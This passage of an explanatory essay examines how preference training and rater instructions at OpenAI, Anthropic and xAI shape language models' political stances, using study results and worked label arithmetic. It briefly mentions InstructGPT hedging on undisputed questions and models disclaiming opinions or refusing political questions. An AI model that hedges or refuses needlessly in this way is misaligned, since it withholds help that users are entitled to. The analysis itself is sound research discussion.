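| Immigration | DPO | +2 | −12 | +10 |
| Immigration | SimPO | +18 | −17 | −1 |
| Climate change action | PPO | +20 | −18 | −1 |
| Climate change action | DPO | +1 | −10 | +10 |
| Climate change action | SimPO | +27 | −24 | −3 |

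The researchers call these changes minimal, which is fair for abortion under PPO, where a few points could easily be noise with only 50 questions on the topic. But on climate change, support rose by 20 points under PPO and 27 under SimPO, which is hard to call minimal. On immigration, SimPO increased support by 18 points, more than the 15-point rise that the researchers cite as evidence of how strongly Alpaca shapes a model.

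The larger entries don't show that human raters imprinted their opinions on the model either, since GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's labels. The three methods also didn't all shift the model's opinions in the same direction. If the labels mainly favoured action on climate change, DPO should have increased support for it too, but almost all of the shift under DPO was towards opposition.

The only change common to all nine rows was a drop in neutral answers. The researchers' plots for this stage show a model that had been trained on WildChat, where most of the neutral answers were refusals. GPT-4 may simply have scored refusals lower for being unhelpful. Once a model stops refusing, its answers may reflect a political lean it already had. Human raters could change the opinions a model expresses in the same way, without considering politics.

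Anthropic's data is the more relevant test because crowdworkers supplied the labels. Bhatia and colleagues report that stances stayed largely stable with this data too. According to them, a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues found a similar pattern in the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini, which suggests that SFT matters beyond small open models.

### The value gap in preference data

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to a low "value gap", meaning that the chosen and rejected answers in a pair mostly take the same stance. To measure this, they found the pairs that resembled their test questions and had GPT-4o estimate how far each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The distance between the two estimates is 0 if identical and about 1.4 if completely opposite. In both datasets, most pairs had a distance close to 0, and the answers differed mainly in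 length, tone and style.

This is the most direct evidence on how often raters can choose between opinions. It agrees with Zhang and colleagues' training experiment, in which labels that always favoured tradition had no visible effect on answers sampled from one model in the usual way.

Bhatia and colleagues' measurement may somewhat understate the gap, because they asked GPT-4o about the stance of the whole conversation, including the user's message, which is the same for both answers. A user who argues passionately against abortion could make the conversation look opposed to it with either answer. The distance also has no direction, so it can't show which stance was preferred when the answers differed.

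A low average gap doesn't rule out a consistent lean among the few pairs that differ. The version of UltraFeedback in this study has 60,908 pairs. If 2% of them concerned contested topics and the answers clearly disagreed in a tenth of those, about 120 pairs would remain. If all 120 concerned a single question, they would be just enough to distinguish a 59% lean from an even split. Spread over 11 topics, they would amount to about 11 pairs each, and chance would often determine which side was preferred more often. The model might still learn a partisan lean shared across the topics if it treated them as related, as the models in Liu and colleagues' experiment did.

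### What happens when the gap is wide

To test whether the data or the algorithms kept stances from changing, Bhatia and colleagues took 9,453 prompts from the two preference datasets and had a Qwen model write one answer supporting the topic and one opposing it. In one version of the resulting dataset, the supporting answer was always the chosen one, and in the other it was always the rejected one. They trained the smaller Llama model on these pairs after it had been trained on WildChat. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the model then took the side of the chosen answers.

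| Topic | Side the labels favoured | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration | Opposition | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Abortion | Support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Abortion | Opposition | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Climate change action | Support | +5 | +44 | +24 |
| Climate change action | Opposition | +4 | +57 | +2 |

Preference labels can overturn what SFT taught when a model is trained with DPO. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO moves a model only part of the way when the labels go against its earlier stance. That describes the immigration results reasonably well, but the 90-point swing towards opposing abortion is nearly all the way.

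Their conclusion that PPO largely preserves the stances from SFT is less secure. They trained with DPO at a learning rate 20 times as high as for PPO or SimPO, so the difference in results could come from the step size as much as from the algorithms. PPO also changed stances much more in models trained on Alpaca. In those models, labels against immigration raised opposition by 37 points under PPO and 26 under DPO. These figures may be wrong, because the paper prints identical changes for a Llama model and a Qwen model, and at least one set is presumably a mistake.

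The researchers also report that DPO moved stances further at a larger beta, which seems surprising under the odds rule because a small beta should mean stronger optimization. The rule may not help much here, because it describes where training ends up. When the same side wins every comparison, the rule predicts that this side will dominate completely at any beta, so beta can affect only how quickly a model gets there.

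### How the two studies fit together

Differences in the data explain most of the apparent conflict between Liu and colleagues, who report that training amplifies opinions, and Bhatia and colleagues, who report that preference training hardly changes them. Every pair in Liu and colleagues' DPO data contrasted a Democratic answer with a Republican one, but such pairs are rare in ordinary preference data.

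In both studies, labels that favoured neither side changed models' stances little. Liu and colleagues' Republican model stayed Republican after training on balanced labels, and in Bhatia and colleagues' experiment, ordinary preference data left most stances from SFT roughly in place. DPO changed stances dramatically when Bhatia and colleagues used an artificial dataset in which the preferred and rejected responses took different stances.

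We don't know how much contrast is enough. Liu and colleagues still found amplification after diluting their opinion data with up to 12,500 general test questions from MMLU, but even at that maximum, opinions would have made up about a sixth of the party data. Opinions probably make up a much smaller share of Anthropic's preference data, and nobody has lowered the proportion step by step until the effect disappears.

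These results suggest that some of the lean attributed to raters' preference labels may instead come from SFT, where opinions can enter through the people who write or select the example answers. A lean that arises this way isn't strictly imprinting, because preference labels didn't cause it. But users would notice no difference, and the same people may be responsible for both the example answers and the labels.

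Opinions can enter a model through example answers or comparison labels, and each route needs a different remedy. A developer who balanced the opinions of the comparison raters but kept the old example answers might change the model's opinions very little, especially with DPO. An experiment could measure each route by recruiting two groups with opposing views and having both write example answers and label comparisons. Training four models, one for each combination of writers and labellers, would show whose opinions a model adopts when its writers and labellers disagree.

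## How instructions to raters shape the opinions that models learn

A company's instructions can influence both its example answers and its comparison labels. OpenAI's contractors used the same labelling instructions to write example answers for InstructGPT and to compare outputs. Ouyang and colleagues say the preferences they aligned the model to depended partly on the instructions, on who gave them, and on the contractors being paid.

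Instructions can reduce the influence of raters' own opinions, for example by telling raters to ignore whether they agree with an answer. They can also replace those opinions with the opinions of whoever wrote the instructions. The labels then reflect a view that perhaps none of the raters hold, and a model trained on them could produce opinions that every rater disagrees with.

### One question under three instructions

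In a hypothetical example, raters from the pool that splits 70–30 in favour of a voting age of 16, with self-agreement of b = 1, compare three answers: one for 16, one for 18 and a balanced one. Every rater prefers the answer that matches their opinion to the balanced one, and the balanced one to the opposing one, by log odds of 0.5 in each case. An instruction to prefer one kind of answer adds 2 to the log odds in favour of that kind. The model is initially equally likely to give each answer, and beta is 0.1.

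| Instruction | Labels for 16 over 18 | Labels for balanced over 16 | Trained model's usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Choose the better answer" | 59% | 45% | For 16 (85%) |
| "Prefer balance" | 59% | 85% | Balanced (over 99.9%) |
| "Prefer answers in favour of 18" | 20% | 45% | For 18 (over 99.9%) |

Telling raters to prefer balanced answers has no effect when they compare an answer that favours 16 with one that favours 18. If the company's model never writes a balanced answer, raters can't reward one, and training still produces a model that favours 16 in 97.7% of its answers.

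Telling raters to prefer 18 is so effective because it shifts every rater in the same direction, whereas their own opinions partly cancel out. A shift of about 0.46 in log odds, less than half the strength of each rater's own opinion, would split the labels evenly between 16 and 18, and a larger shift would produce more labels for 18.

A rule that only asks raters to set their opinions aside has to work very well to keep those opinions out of the model. If the rule halved raters' self-agreement, the share of labels preferring 16 to 18 would fall from 59.2% to 54.9%. A model trained on those labels and limited to those two answers would still choose 16 in 87.7% of its answers.

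### What OpenAI and Anthropic told raters in 2022

OpenAI asked InstructGPT's contractors to reward answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. It told them to put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

The order in which raters prioritize helpfulness and truthfulness could matter for a loaded question such as "Why are politicians so scared of letting 16-year-olds vote?" A rater who puts helpfulness first might reward an answer that assumes politicians are scared, while one who puts truthfulness first might prefer an answer that questions this. The evaluation instructions tell raters that the answer to a similar question, why Hillary Clinton went to jail, should correct the premise. Changing the priorities could therefore reduce user-matching even with the same raters.

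The instructions give much less guidance on the bare question. Two polite, accurate answers about the voting age can both be helpful, truthful and harmless. For borderline cases, OpenAI told raters to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. A rater who favours a voting age of 16 could follow that advice and choose the answer that supports it.

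Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged too much partly because they had told the contractors to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. The pumpkin would most likely explode. If they are right, a general instruction about tone made the model hedge even on questions that nobody disputes. The same hedging would look like political balance if the question were about the voting age.

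Anthropic gave its crowdworkers more freedom in the same year. Bai and colleagues wanted tasks that drew on people's intuitions, and hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as worthwhile as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. A crowd's combined judgment is more accurate when its members' errors cancel out, which is less likely when a few workers supply most of the labels.

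Even these workers had a page of advanced instructions, which compared a good assistant to a friend or an expert and asked for extra humility on important or sensitive questions. It also told workers not to reward an assistant that claimed to have a personal life, for example by mentioning a son who was good with animals. That rule was about honesty, but it could also have taught the model to disclaim opinions. Asked "Do you think one skin color is better?", the trained model replied that it was just an AI assistant and had no opinion on that. The starting model may already have tended to answer this way, so the rule is only one possible cause.

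Anthropic's method of collecting labels probably also removed some political preferences. Anthropic let workers show how strongly they preferred a response and instructed them to choose a button near the middle if the two were equally good. Bai and colleagues then left out comparisons with the weakest level of preference. If a worker saw no difference in quality, the label would often have been dropped when the worker had only a slight political preference, but kept when that preference was strong.

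### Asking raters to be neutral

OpenAI addressed political opinion in February 2023, after users complained that ChatGPT was biased. *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) explains that OpenAI's raters (the company calls them reviewers) follow written guidelines and discuss them with the company in weekly meetings. Because OpenAI can't foresee every message, the guidelines cover broad categories, and the model has to generalize from the raters' judgements. One example instruction is to "avoid taking a position on controversial topics".

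OpenAI also told raters in the guidelines not to favour any political group, and called any biases that still emerged "bugs, not features". This is good evidence of what the company wanted but weaker evidence of what raters did, since someone can try to be neutral and still find the answer they agree with clearer. OpenAI seemed to accept this. It promised clearer instructions about bias and said it was working on sharing aggregated demographic information about its raters, whose demographics could be another source of bias.

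A neutrality rule also needs a definition of which topics are controversial. Kopytoff (2023), in *'I can't answer that'*, describes the July 2022 guidelines, which OpenAI updated that December. A section on "culture war" topics lists abortion, homosexuality and transgender rights. ChatGPT may give a user an argument for using more fossil fuels. It shouldn't argue for genocide or terrorist attacks in its own voice, but it can describe the arguments that historical people and movements made.

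Few raters would object to how those examples are classified, but the rule can still replace a rater's opinion, because raters no longer decide for themselves whether a question has two legitimate sides. A rater who thinks it is simply wrong to oppose transgender rights, or to support abortion, must reward an answer that treats the question as open.

The Model Spec, a public document on how OpenAI's models should behave, later took over some of this work. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented a first draft that May. According to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Reveals Internal Rules for ChatGPT* (2024), the company intended researchers and data labelers to use it as guidelines when creating training data. One of the rules, quoted in the article's headline, is "Don't Try to Change Anyone's Mind". A model that follows it could still mention a preference for 16 but shouldn't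 argue for it insistently.

In February 2025, OpenAI updated its Model Spec to put more weight on intellectual freedom. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* describes the update as letting ChatGPT engage with more controversial topics, with an emphasis on neutrality and multiple perspectives. More recently, Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* quoted an OpenAI spokesperson who pointed to the Spec's instruction to "assume an objective point of view".

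Neutrality and objectivity can require different answers. A neutral answer on the voting age gives both sides, but an objective answer on whether vaccines cause autism does not. Raters asked for objectivity must judge which kind of question they face, and their politics may affect that judgement. González Barman and colleagues argue that moral and political values can't be kept out of decisions about which claims to accept, partly because people have to decide how much evidence is enough. They still aim for objectivity but expect it to come from contrasting several perspectives, whereas OpenAI's guidelines ask each rater to be impartial.

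The same spokesperson said that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any detectable political bias. If that figure covers all traffic, the rate among answers to political questions could be much higher, since most messages have nothing to do with politics. For example, if one message in a thousand asked a contested political question, 0.01% of all responses would equal a tenth of the answers to those questions. OpenAI also made the measurement itself, and the result depends on what the company counts as bias.

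### Reports about xAI's tutors

xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, calls its raters "AI tutors". Its instructions to them are known through the press. CBS News cites a Business Insider investigation that found that the company told tutors to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". The onboarding documents reportedly also said that Grok shouldn't "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", and that it should avoid claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they don't.

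The last rule resembles OpenAI's instruction about Hillary Clinton, and almost everyone wants a chatbot to reject some claims. Its effect depends on who decides that one side has no merit. The instruction to look for woke ideology differs because it names a fault associated with one political side, and it could bias the labels even if every mark were fair. Suppose 20% of left-leaning answers and 20% of right-leaning answers push an opinion on the user. If tutors notice 80% of the cases they have been told to look for and 40% of the others, they will mark down 16% of the left-leaning answers and only 8% of the right-leaning ones, and training would then move the model to the right.

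These reports fit xAI's public aims. PBS's *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) describes programmers working under Elon Musk's direction to eliminate "woke ideology" from Grok's replies. In a statement to Fox News about a later version, an xAI spokesperson called Grok "the only non-woke AI in existence" and said the company had built it to pursue maximum truth. The statement doesn't address what the tutors were told.

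It is unclear whether the tutors' labels changed Grok's opinions. Users noticed a shift to the right in July 2025, which Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI attributed to a change that xAI had just made to Grok's system prompt (Fortune, 2025). A system prompt is text that a company places before every conversation, and editing it changes a model's answers immediately, without new labels or training. Because the shift was sudden and came just after the edit, the prompt is a much better explanation than months of rating.

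Musk's own evidence is also hard to interpret. He shared chatbots' answers to the question of whether America is on stolen land. Grok answered "No", ChatGPT and Claude eventually answered "yes", and Gemini called the matter complex. The companies had different base models, raters, instructions and system prompts, and any of these could have produced the difference. Musk also chose which answers to share, so they may not be typical.

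### Isolating the effect of instructions

The best test would give the same raters the same pairs of answers under two sets of instructions, train a model on each set of labels, and ask both models political questions. OpenAI came close to having this data, because its instructions to InstructGPT's contractors ranked their priorities in two different orders. But the company used one order for training labels and the other for evaluation, so it had no second model to compare. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how instructions affect the labels and, through them, the model.

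The claim that instructions to raters change models' political opinions is therefore an inference from documents and from the behaviour of individual models. The inference is reasonable, because the experiments with artificial labels show that consistent preferences can change a model substantially. It is uncertain, however, how consistently people follow a rule about politics, especially one they disagree with.

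Such an experiment is much easier when the rater is a language model, because a researcher can change the rules and have the model relabel everything. Constitutional AI already relies on written rules, and according to *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way*, Anthropic's engineers write them. One principle is to choose the most helpful, honest and harmless response, and another is to avoid toxic, racist or sexist responses. *SpecEval* (2025) reports that Anthropic also describes using a constitution to train traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness into its models.

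With an AI rater, who writes the principles matters more than who does the rating. None of the principles just mentioned settles the voting age, though, so the judging model relies on whatever lean it already has. With a single judge, there are no raters with the opposite lean to offset it. If the judge favours 16 by log odds of only 0.2, 55.0% of its labels will favour 16. At a beta of 0.1, the trained model will then favour 16 in 88% of its answers, compared with 69% for a model trained on labels from the 70–30 human pool with equally weak opinions. If the developer always records the judge's more probable choice instead of sampling its choices, even the slightest lean decides every label.

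*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) compared a model trained on principles drafted by the American public with one trained on principles drafted by a company. If the judge, the prompts and the starting model stay the same, a difference between the two models must come from the principles or from chance in training. The comparison can't separate the effect of the public's opinions from the effect of the wording, since the two lists can also differ in length and in how specific they are. If the models had the same politics, the judge might not have applied the principles to political questions.

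### Asking the public about the rules

In 2023, OpenAI proposed that the public should help decide its models' defaults and limits, to avoid concentrating too much power in one company. In a later step, described in *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. The company reports that respondents largely agreed with the document, and that it adopted some changes where they didn't.

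Someone who supports a voting age of 16 and someone who supports 18 might both accept a rule that a chatbot should set out the arguments and leave the decision to the user. People probably agree on rules like this more easily than on opinions. Broad support for the Spec is therefore plausible, but it wouldn't show that the resulting answers match anybody's politics.

OpenAI also kept a lot of control over the exercise, since it wrote the document that it compared people's views with and decided which changes to adopt. A thousand people is a small sample of the whole world. If the sample had matched the world's population by country, only about 40 people would have been American, about as many as OpenAI hired to label data for InstructGPT.

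### More than one consensus

Public input works best when there is a consensus. Carpenter (2023), in *Large language model alignment "bias" and cultural consensus theory*, doubts that there always is one. He argues that "truthful" and "harmless" require subjective judgement, and that OpenAI "implicitly or explicitly" chose the point of view of a West Coast American liberal. He thinks OpenAI could just as easily have chosen that of the American right, and other people would have complained.

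One suggestion is to borrow cultural consensus theory from anthropology. Romney, Weller and Batchelder introduced the theory in 1986, and it allows for more than one "truth", so different groups of raters can each be accurate by their own group's standard. An earlier model, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for cases where several doctors classify the same medical record, assumes that each record has one true answer. It estimates both that answer and how accurate and biased each doctor is.

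The difference matters greatly for political labels. In the 70–30 pool, a rater who holds the minority view sides with the majority's answer 26.9% of the time. If this happened on many questions, a method that assumes a single truth could estimate that the rater was wrong more often than chance and treat each of their labels as evidence for the opposite answer. The minority's labels would then strengthen the majority's case, whereas under majority voting they would only be outvoted. A model that allows two truths could instead identify two groups of competent raters who disagree.

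Carpenter's post is a proposal and contains no data. One reader asked how he had identified ChatGPT's ideology, since it had refused to take a side on the Political Compass. Others pointed out that its answers changed with small differences in wording. Carpenter explained in the comments that he wanted to give ChatGPT the same questionnaires that people answer, but he conceded that it would refuse some questions and that forcing it to respond could make the answers worthless.

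Applying the method to the raters would avoid that problem, because they do choose between answers. But it needs a record of who judged what and several judgements of each item, which most InstructGPT comparisons lack. And if the method finds that one group of raters consistently favours 16 and another 18, the developer still has to decide whether the model should give one group's answer or present both views.
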